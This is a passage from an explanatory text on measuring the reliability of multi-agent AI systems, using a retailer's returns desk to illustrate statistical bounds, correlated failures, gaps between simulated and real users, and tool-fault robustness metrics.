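How much a tester can claim depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit on what tests can show. Showing that a returns desk fails in fewer than one in 100 cases may be enough for small refunds, and that takes only 300 cases without a failure, if the cases are independent and representative.

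### Fixing a failure and testing again

In practice the retailer will find failures, change the agents' instructions and run the test again. This improves the desk but makes the pass rate harder to interpret. Suppose the desk fails six of its 165 cases, the retailer rewrites the policy agent's instructions until those six pass, and all 165 pass on the next run. The rule of three does not apply to that run, because the retailer has adjusted the desk to those cases. To use the rule, the retailer has to test the desk on new cases.

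Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because testing tends to find the common faults first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

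A repair may also introduce a new fault. Most models of how software improves assume that every repair works, which Littlewood and Strigini consider an unsafe assumption for critical systems. It seems especially doubtful for agents, since changing one sentence in an agent's instructions can affect how it treats every case. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise developers to record every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and to retest whatever it affects. It is hard for the retailer to know what a change affects, especially when the policy agent's rulings become the refund agent's input.

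### Conditions the test leaves out

Everything so far has assumed that the test cases resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another. The tasks in τ-bench, for instance, were written by somebody rather than randomly sampled from any shop's customers.

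Let e be the share of the desk's real work that falls outside the tested conditions, such as cases with photos, or with suppliers whose agents the test didn't include. Let p be the failure rate in the tested conditions and q the failure rate in the others. The overall failure rate is

F = (1 − e)p + eq

The test contains no information about q, which could be as high as 1. The worst case is therefore

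F = (1 − e)p + e

With p at 1.8% and e at 5%, F may be as high as 6.7%. More tests of the same kind reduce p but leave e unchanged:

| Clean cases, all from the tested conditions | Upper bound on p | Worst overall failure rate if e = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 165 | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Halving e lowers the worst case more than any number of extra tests could. With 165 clean cases and e at 2.5%, the worst case is 4.3%. The retailer could halve e by adding photos to the test or by passing cases with photos to its staff.

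The worst case assumes that the desk fails on everything unfamiliar, which is unlikely for a system that generalises. If it failed on one in five of those cases, F would be at most 2.7%. The retailer can't assume that figure, but it can test thirty cases drawn at random from the neglected 5%. If the desk passed all thirty, q would be at most 9.5% and F at most 2.2%, a tighter limit on F than 300,000 tests of familiar cases would give. The bounds on q and on the failure rate for familiar cases each hold with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.

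Richard and colleagues, writing about military systems, similarly find that existing evidence does not support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. Once the methods mature, testers could support narrower claims, such as that a system performs acceptably within a mission whose limits they have stated. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. At the returns desk, such a claim might be that fewer than 2% of written English complaints about faulty goods under $200 end in the wrong refund.

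### Reweighting the test cases

Often the test does include a kind of case but in the wrong proportion. The retailer can correct for this by reweighting. Suppose that 160 of 200 test cases are ordinary returns, with 4 failures, and 40 are product recalls, with 6 failures. The failure rates are 2.5% and 15%, and the test as a whole has a failure rate of 5%. If a large recall then makes up half of the desk's real work, the better forecast is

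0.5 × 2.5% + 0.5 × 15% = 8.75%

Equivalently, each test case's weight is its kind's share of real use divided by that kind's share of the test. Each ordinary return counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, and each recall counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times.

The correction makes the estimate less certain because a few cases now account for much of the total weight. To estimate how many equally weighted cases would be as informative, a standard formula divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here the result is 200²/312.5 = 128, which is 72 fewer than the retailer's 200 cases.

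Reweighting can't be done when the test has no cases of some kind, because the weight would be the real share divided by zero and there is no result to multiply by it. If the test has two cases of that kind and both passed, the formula works, but the forecast for a large part of the desk's work then depends on two cases. Reweighting also assumes that each kind of case fails at the same rate in the test and in use. If the test's recall customers give their serial numbers at once and the real ones can't find them, changing the proportions won't remove the error.

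### Estimating how much is still unseen

To use the worst-case formula, the retailer needs a value for e. It can find part of this value by counting the cases in the desk's records that belong to known kinds the test leaves out. If these are 3% of the cases, e is at least about 3%. The rest of e comes from kinds that have never appeared in the records, and the retailer can estimate their share with a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

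The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next case will be of a new kind is

N₁/N

where N is the number of recorded cases and N₁ the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Suppose the retailer sorts 20,000 past cases into kinds and finds 400 kinds with a single case each. The estimated chance that the next case is of a new kind is 400/20,000, or 2%. Together with the 3% of known but untested kinds, this makes e about 5%.

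The formula comes from imagining that each recorded case in turn arrived last. A case would then have been new exactly when it is the only one of its kind in the records. This is true of N₁ of the N cases, so N₁/N estimates how often the latest case is of a new kind.

The estimate depends heavily on how the retailer defines a kind. If two cases are the same kind only when every word matches, nearly every case is new and the estimate approaches 100%. If the only kinds are "faulty" and "not faulty", the estimate is zero. The useful definition separates cases that call for different actions or that might affect the agents differently, but it is hard to judge in advance which differences will affect the agents.

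Interactions between agents can make the unseen share much larger. Suppose 1,000 of the recorded returns each involved four partner agents, and 300 of the 8,855 possible groups occur exactly once among them. The chance that the next such return brings together a new group is about 30%, even if the desk has dealt with each of the 20 types many times. Whether a new group is a new condition depends on whether the partners affect one another. A new group may cause no difficulty if each agent only sends the desk one message, but it might if the agents negotiate over who pays for the courier.

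The estimate also assumes that the future resembles the past. If a supplier replaces its agent next week, last year's records will not reflect the change. A replay of 20,000 returns will also probably miss a kind of case that occurs once in 100,000.

### When failures come together

The rule of three assumes that test cases are independent, but they often share something, such as a template, a product, a faulty tool or a policy sentence that the model misreads. The 114 telecom tasks of Barres and colleagues, for example, combine parts from 15 groups. An agent that can't handle one of those parts is likely to fail many of the tasks that contain it.

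Let r be the correlation between the results of any two cases, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always pass or fail together. If each result has variance σ², the variance of the average of n results is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

An average of m independent results has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

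m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Even a weak correlation has a large effect if all the cases share it. With 165 cases and r = 0.05, m is about 18, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect run rises from 1.8% to roughly 15%. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, which is 20 here, so even a million such cases would give no more evidence than 20 independent ones. Cases could be correlated in this way if every test used the same simulated customer model and that model never behaved in the way that makes the desk fail.

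More often the correlation exists only within groups. Suppose the 165 cases consist of 33 templates with five variants each, and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The formula then applies to each group of five, so the whole test is equivalent to 165/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 55 independent cases, and the upper bound is a little over 5%. Adding five more variants of each template would take 165 new cases and raise the equivalent number of independent cases only from 55 to 60. Adding five new templates with one case each would achieve the same increase.

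These bounds are approximate because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the chance of a perfect run. The correlation, r, can also be hard to estimate. If no case fails, the results don't vary, so the tester has to estimate r from earlier versions of the desk that did fail, or from a similar system.

Pan and colleagues show how accounting for clustered failures can change a conclusion drawn from field data. They analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during road tests in California. For Waymo, the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events had been independent. A simple analysis suggested that Waymo's rate per mile was falling slightly. After they widened the margin of error to account for the extra variation, they could no longer distinguish the trend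 from no change.

In a multi-agent system, correlation also limits how much one agent can protect against another's mistakes. Suppose the retailer adds a checking agent that reviews the policy agent's rulings, and that each gets 5% of cases wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. But some cases are harder than others. Suppose 10% are hard, and each agent fails on 41% of those and on 1% of the rest. Each still has an error rate of 5%, but the chance that both are wrong is

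0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 1.7%

This is almost seven times the figure for independent errors, even though neither agent influences the other. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason separately written programs fail together. Two agents built on the same model may share further weaknesses.

Butler and Finelli describe the best-known experiment on whether different versions of a program fail independently, which Knight and Leveson conducted. Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. These were conventional programs, but difficult inputs can also cause language-model agents to fail together. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against multiplying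 the reliabilities of separate agents unless there is evidence that they fail independently.

Such evidence is hard to get when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and a tester who concluded from this that the programs fail independently would judge the system hundreds of times more reliable than it is. The retailer therefore has to run the policy agent and the checking agent on the same cases and count how often both are wrong. To show that both are wrong in fewer than 0.25% of cases, it would need about 1,200 independent cases without a joint error.

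## Simulated users compared with real people

If the model that plays the customer behaves unlike real customers, adding test cases will not reduce the resulting error. Two studies from early 2026 measured this error by replacing the model with people while keeping the agent and the tasks the same.

### How a simulated user works

With a simulated user, a test of the returns desk might go like this:

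1. The tester writes a private brief, which the agent never sees. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), a test of simulated users, the brief contains a persona, a goal, and what the customer does and doesn't know. Here it might describe someone who bought a coffee machine five weeks ago, wants a refund because it leaks, and can't find the order number.
2. The tester adds general rules, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving a detail, and never inventing missing information.
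3. The simulator writes the opening message. The agent reads it, calls its tools and replies.
4. The simulator writes its next message based on the brief and the conversation so far. In symbols, it draws a message x from the probabilities u(x | c, H), where c is the brief and H is the conversation.
5. The exchange continues until the simulator writes a stop marker or reaches a limit on the number of messages. A program then scores the result.
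6. In some tests the simulator also grades the agent, for example by filling in a satisfaction survey.

The model that simulates the user was usually trained to be an assistant. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training rewards helpful, explicit answers, whereas real users may be vague, impatient or uncooperative.

### 451 people in the simulator's place

The larger study is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues published in March 2026 and later revised. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks in τ-bench, the airline and retail test, which gave 495 conversations. Each person read a customer's instructions, chatted with a GPT-5.2 agent and filled in a survey. Thirty-one language models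 then played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people as customers, under τ-bench's own scoring rule. Its completion rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%. Changing only the customer produced a sim-to-real gap of up to about 14 percentage points.

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues defined the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

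USI = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The four D terms compare behaviour. They cover communication style, the amount and timing of information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several features, such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If M is the figure for the simulator and H the figure for people, the feature's score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

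For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. This gives a score of 100 × (2 × 15.3)/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Equal percentages would score 100.

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty. At each level they took the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, then averaged these differences, weighted by the number of tasks. For example, if half the tasks are easy and half are hard, an agent might complete 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones with a simulator, but 80% and 40% with people. Both averages are 60%, but the ECE is 0.10 because the success rates differ by 10 percentage points at each level.

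The last term, Eval, compares the simulator's survey ratings with people's. It is 100 × (1 − the average difference between the two), with ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

Groups of real people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

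The index weights all six parts equally, which may not suit every use. For a retailer that only wants to forecast its agent's success rate, calibration error (ECE) matters most. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a USI of 61.9, but its ECE was 0.086, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a much better USI, 73.5, but twice the ECE.

### What simulated customers do differently

In the study, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three messages, while the participant took eight.

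Simulators also give more of their information early. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. An agent that receives everything at the start doesn't have to work out what is missing, though that is much of the intake agent's job at the returns desk.

When something goes wrong, simulated users tend to change course politely. In an airline task where the agent opened the wrong booking, the human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to a different booking. Across the study, GPT-4o proposed a change of plan in 19.1% of its messages and people in 8.4% of theirs. Software produced these figures by searching all the messages for certain phrases, so they don't show how often a customer was reacting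 to a mistake.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares how simulated and real users respond when an assistant challenges their stated position and when it endorses it. The study's main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less than real users did, and tended to repeat its request instead of objecting. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users.

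The main simulator objected mostly when the assistant was factually wrong, and it even corrected the position it was supposed to hold. A test with such a simulator would include few mistaken customers who refuse to give way. Giving the simulator examples of real user messages did not fix this, but a prompt that limited what it knew restored its reaction to disagreement.

### Whether the agent succeeded

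The participants and τ-bench's scoring program often disagreed about the result. People judged 70.6% of the officially failed runs successful, and 33% of the officially passed runs unsuccessful or only partly successful. Since 63.6% of runs passed, the two verdicts differed in nearly half of all runs:

0.364 × 0.706 + 0.636 × 0.33 ≈ 0.47

Some of this arises because τ-bench accepts only one ending for each task, while a customer may be content with another. An agent also passes when it correctly refuses a forbidden request, even though the customer leaves without what they wanted. Participants marked some conversations as unsuccessful because of a policy the agent had explained, and 81% of those had officially passed.

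The participants can also misjudge the outcome. Customers can't see the database, so they may believe they received a refund that never went through, and they have no reason to complain about one that breaks the retailer's rules. The retailer needs to measure separately whether the record is right and whether the customer is satisfied.

Simulators are also poor judges of how a conversation felt. When GPT-5.1 graded the same conversations as the participants, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than they did on a three-point scale. It graded task completion slightly more strictly than they did.

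### Differences between simulators and between people

In a study published in January 2026, Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and first varied only the model simulating the customer. Across τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two testers who chose different simulators could therefore report results almost nine points apart for the same agent.

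The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference remained statistically significant after they accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

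Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The simulator's calibration error was also higher for speakers of the vernacular, at 20.3 points against 11.7. Because the study recruited by race and dialect together, it can't show which features of the messages caused the difference. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

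The causes of failure also differed between simulated customers and real people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with each group. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with real people. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the real ones. A developer who studies only simulated failures might therefore neglect customers who misunderstand a question or forget part of their request.

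### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators make the agent look better than it is, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. On the hardest tasks in simulation, the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

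The averages point the same way in both studies. Seshadri and colleagues' simulated success rate was 50.0% overall, compared with 45.2% for American participants. The underestimate appears only when they split the tasks by difficulty, and the two studies did this differently:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks given to people | 165, airline and retail | 18, retail |
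| Measure of a task's difficulty | Average success across all the simulators | Five runs with one simulator |
| Participants | United States | United States, India, Kenya, Nigeria |

Seshadri and colleagues grouped tasks by how often the agent succeeded with the simulator, with three tasks at each level from zero to five successes in five runs. At the lowest level, the simulated success rate is zero by definition, so the rate with real people could only match or exceed it. A task can also land at that level by chance. If the agent's true success rate on a task with the simulator is 30%, it will fail all five runs with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Some of the underestimate may therefore come from this grouping. New simulated runs on the same tasks would show how much.

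Some of the difference may be real, however. Barres and colleagues found that simulated retail customers often make errors. A task can look impossible because the simulator keeps misreading its instructions. The overestimate on the middling tasks is harder to explain by sorting, although it rests on only three tasks.

### Customers who don't write in English

Both studies used only English. For other languages, the best evidence comes from tests of single requests without a simulated customer. Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, took English requests from an existing test of tool use and translated them into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language with much less training text. They left the tools in English. Liu and colleagues give these error rates from the work:

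| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Most of the extra errors in Chinese and Hindi came from untranslated words rather than misunderstanding. The models usually picked the right tool but copied words from the request into software that accepted only English, as with the Spanish complaint at the returns desk.

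Luo and colleagues tested this explanation by translating each request except the words the tool needed, which stayed in English. Errors fell sharply, and some models did at least as well as they had in English. In Igbo, the models copied fewer words but misunderstood more requests.

The researchers then tried telling the model to write values in English, translating the request beforehand, and translating the values afterwards. All three reduced the language errors in Chinese and Hindi, but none brought performance back to the English level. Translation can change a word that the software needs in its exact form. For Igbo, the remedies helped little and sometimes made things worse.

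These rates would probably be lower with more forgiving software, because the test requires an exact match and counts a synonym as an error. Newer models also seem to fail mainly for reasons other than language. *BabelArena* (2026), whose models include GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, attributes only 3% to 5% of failures explicitly to language. Because that is a share of failures, a retailer can't use it to work out how much more often the agent fails in Chinese than in English.

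Translation can also change what a request implies. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a user with two American contacts asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US". The English wording implies that there is only one. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the mismatch and asked about it, which was the correct response, in all three English attempts. It failed all three attempts in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian.

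Simulated users can be less reliable when a test is translated. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, found that simulated users made more critical errors in those languages than in English. An agent's lower score in those languages may therefore partly reflect the simulated user's errors.

### Whether better simulators solve the problem

The easiest remedy to try is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

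Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results too. Limiting polite phrases improved calibration for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points and worsened it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Giving the simulator a name and home city from the participant's country helped for India, made almost no difference for Nigeria, and increased the error for Kenya by 8.6 points.

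Prompting was no more successful for simulated search users. The default simulator in *AutoSim* (2026) wrote 37.5 words per message, and real users wrote 12.8. The researchers tried a terse instruction, repeated revisions and real examples. After each change, a program could still separate simulated from real sessions. It scored at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Simulators trained on human conversations have worked better, at least recently. Agents had lower success rates with the four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested than with real people. The researchers attributed this to the simulators' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to greater realism, so a simulator that makes an agent fail more often is not necessarily more like a person.

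In October 2026, Phan and colleagues introduced MIMESIS, a model much smaller than the leading assistants. They trained it to predict users' next messages in real conversations, then on users' own accounts of why they wrote what they did. Finally, they rewarded it for 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as not stating its criteria, changing its demands or not answering a clarifying question.

On a version of the USI without the survey part, MIMESIS scored 80.2, GPT-5.5 scored 76.7, and an earlier trained simulator, Osim-8B, scored 80.4. People scored 91.8. MIMESIS had a larger advantage over GPT-5.5 in calibration error (0.069 versus 0.188), even though its communication style was slightly less like people's. For forecasting an agent's success rate, whether a simulator makes the task as hard as people do may matter more than whether it sounds like them.

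The same work reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds 82% to 84% of the time when leading general-purpose models play the customers, and 63.6% of the time with people. That would be a larger gap than Zhou and colleagues found. But they reported the same 63.6% for people, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. If both figures come from the same conversations, part of the gap reflects a better agent, and the calibration errors have the same weakness.

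### Checking a sample with people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. Testers should then report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions still hold.

The retailer can estimate how many conversations it needs. If the true success rate is around 64% and the conversations are independent, the 95% margin of error for n conversations is

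1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / n)

With 200 conversations, the margin of error is about 6.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 14-point gap from a well-measured simulated score but not a 5-point gap. At the pace Seshadri and colleagues allowed, they would take 29 to 33 hours of people's time. Reducing the margin to 3 points would require nearly 1,000 conversations.

The sample can also correct the simulated score. Suppose the desk succeeds in 78% of all test cases with simulated customers. On the sample, it succeeds in 77% with simulated customers and 62% with people. The corrected estimate is

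78 + (62 − 77) = 63%

This correction applies only to one version of the desk and one group of customers. If the retailer changes the intake agent to ask fewer questions, the score with people might fall while the simulated score stays the same, because the simulator provides the details without being asked.

Each study tested people with a single agent model and only on customer-service tasks, so neither establishes how large the gap is with other models or tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large difference in behaviour between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing. The problem therefore extends beyond customer service, but its size still has to be measured in each setting.

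The participants were also playing a role, with instructions to follow and no money at stake in the refund. A real customer with a leaking coffee machine may argue for longer, give up sooner or telephone the shop instead. The 63.6% is a better estimate than the simulated 77.8%, but it may still differ from the result with real customers.

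## Clean tools and frozen data compared with changing ones

The people who played customers in those two studies still dealt with an agent whose tools worked. Lookups returned the right record, and nobody else changed the database during the conversation. The 63.6% success rate with real people therefore also depends on conditions that a live returns desk has only some of the time.

### One refund when the tools misbehave

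A test usually guarantees that every call returns a complete answer, that formats and tool names stay fixed, that the instructions cover the case, and that only the agent changes the records. Any of these guarantees can fail while the desk is handling the $140 coffee machine:

- The payment service times out. Before trying again, the refund agent should check whether the money has already moved.
- The order lookup returns only the first page of the customer's purchases. The coffee machine is on the second page, so the intake agent replies that the shop never sold it.
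- A software update renames `order_id` to `orderId`. The software rejects the call, and the agent has to work out the new name from the error message. If the update instead switches amounts from dollars to cents, the software accepts "140" and pays $1.40.
- The refund agent picks the wrong one of two similarly named refund tools. The tool pays the customer but doesn't notify the supplier.
- The policy agent reads last night's copy of the order records. It approves the refund, although a member of staff sent the customer a replacement this morning.
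- An employee issues store credit while the refund agent is preparing the payment. The record was correct when the policy agent read it and is now out of date. (Other agents can interfere in the same way.)
- The rules exempt faulty goods from the 30-day limit but don't explain who decides whether a machine is faulty. The agent has to ask or guess.

### Failures with and without an error message

Some of these faults produce an error message, while others produce a wrong answer that looks ordinary. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much this difference matters. The study used 24 multi-step tasks from an established test of tool use and planted at most one fault in each run. It tested six models, two each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In each pair, one model reasons at length before it answers and the other doesn't.

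| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final records matched those of a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents nearly always reacted to an error message, whatever the error was. They missed about four in ten of the wrong values.

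The first row is the baseline for the others. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended with the same records only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, only the missing tool clearly did damage. A tester who compared each faulty run with a single clean one might conclude that timeouts spoil 40% of tasks, even though most of that difference occurs without any fault.

The last column compares only the final database records, so wrong values look harmless there. If an agent reads a wrong refund amount and tells it to the customer, the database doesn't change.

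The models that reason at length noticed problems less often than their partners, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next step more often, by 10.4 points. They recovered about equally well. Telling one pair of models to check every result made no measurable difference. A language model used what each agent wrote next to judge whether it had noticed a fault, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

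The harness can catch some of these faults with ordinary code. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) describes a layer that checks each call's tool name, required fields and structure, then returns a detailed error report so the model can repair the call. This check would catch the renamed order number but not the $1.40 refund, because "140" is a valid amount.

### Four measures of reliability

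A success rate doesn't show whether a system fails on the same cases every time, or how badly it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four further measures, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Consistency is the similarity between repeated runs of the same task. Its main component is outcome consistency:

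C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. Suppose two versions of the returns desk each settle 60% of cases. The first always succeeds on the same 60% and always fails on the rest, so p is 1 or 0 for every case and C is 1. The second succeeds in three runs out of five on every case, so C is (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. The retailer could learn which cases the first version fails on and send them to staff, but it couldn't do that with the second. The full consistency score is the average of C and two other components, which measure how similar the agent's actions are from run to run and how steady its costs are.

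Robustness is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1:

R = min(A₁ / A₀, 1)

If the desk settles 80% of cases normally and 72% when tools sometimes fail, R is 72/80, or 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues calculate this ratio for tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests, then average the three.

Predictability depends on how well the agent can judge its own work. After each task it gives its confidence, c, between 0 and 1. The result, y, is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

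P = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Suppose the desk gets eight of ten cases right. If it reports 90% confidence in all ten, P is 0.83. If it reports 95% for the eight successes and 30% for the two failures, P is 0.98, and the retailer knows which two to check.

Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

S = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

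A language model grades the severity of each violation, and the grades count as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. A desk that breaks a rule in 4% of cases with an average severity of 0.5 scores 0.98 for safety, while a desk that does something catastrophic in 1% of cases scores higher, at 0.99. Because averages can hide rare disasters, safety is kept separate from the overall reliability score, which is the mean of the other three measures.

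### Why reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues first published their study in February 2026 and have since added newer models. It now covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku (early 2024) to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash (spring 2026). Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from a test called GAIA and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that have no known faults. Accuracy rose steadily on both tests, but overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

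This can happen because of how consistency is calculated. If a model goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time, its accuracy rises by 50 percentage points, but its outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0. At a 75% success rate, outcome consistency is only 0.25. Outcome consistency was low for all the models in the study, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

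Predictability improved only in part. Recent models estimate their overall success rate much better than older ones did, but on GAIA they have become no better at telling which of their answers are wrong.

Most models already scored close to 1 on robustness to tool faults and changed formats, so they had little room to improve. Rewording the request with the kinds of typos and abbreviations real users write still lowered some models' results considerably.

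The high score for tool faults comes from a mild test. The harness starts a fault in 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retries the call itself, up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent receives a fault only if all three retries fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

That is about 2% of calls. The renamed fields are also a mild change, because the tool descriptions already contain the new names when the task begins.

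One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. A better objection is that the overall score weights three measures equally and leaves out safety, which has improved noticeably in recent models, so part of the lag in reliability depends on what the score includes. The study also used only two tests, with one harness for each.

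### Hidden rules and messy information

Real work also involves rules that nobody has written down and information that is hard to find. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built both into a grid game. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 25 squares around it, sometimes wrongly. Some tiles have hidden effects, and hazards spread. Conditions change every 25 moves, the game teleports the agent every 50, and the agent's actions become less reliable after 100.

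Each model played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. Gemini 3 Pro won 50% on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest, while GPT-5.2 fell from 48% to 26%. Qwen3-235B won one game out of 150. No model came first on every size.

These results don't show how much harm the changing conditions did, because the main experiment has no matching set of undisturbed games. The four stronger models' wins took 23 to 85 moves on average, and many therefore came before the change at move 100. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested disturbances one at a time, and some seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it was teleported every ten moves, perhaps because it saw more of the map. But each win rate in these tests comes from only five games, so one lucky win adds 20 percentage points.

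*AgentGym2* has the direct comparison that the grid game lacks. Its 437 tasks cover research, data analysis and the use of unfamiliar tools, and the best of 15 models, GPT-5, completed 46% of them. For some of the tasks, the researchers then removed one difficulty at a time:

| What the cleaner version changed | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, cleaner | Gemini 2.5 Pro, original | Gemini 2.5 Pro, cleaner |
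|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the agent information it had to find in files | 49.6% | 61.7% | 18.7% | 33.3% |
| Gave the agent tools it had to discover | 46.8% | 53.6% | 26.9% | 33.3% |
| Removed the user's false memories from the request | 40.7% | 48.1% | 25.0% | 27.8% |

The messy conditions lowered scores by 3 to 15 points. GPT-5 still failed 38% to 52% of the cleaner tasks, so messiness explains only a minority of its failures. Both models date from 2025. Newer ones probably score higher in every column, but the difference between the columns may not have shrunk.

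### Frozen and live websites

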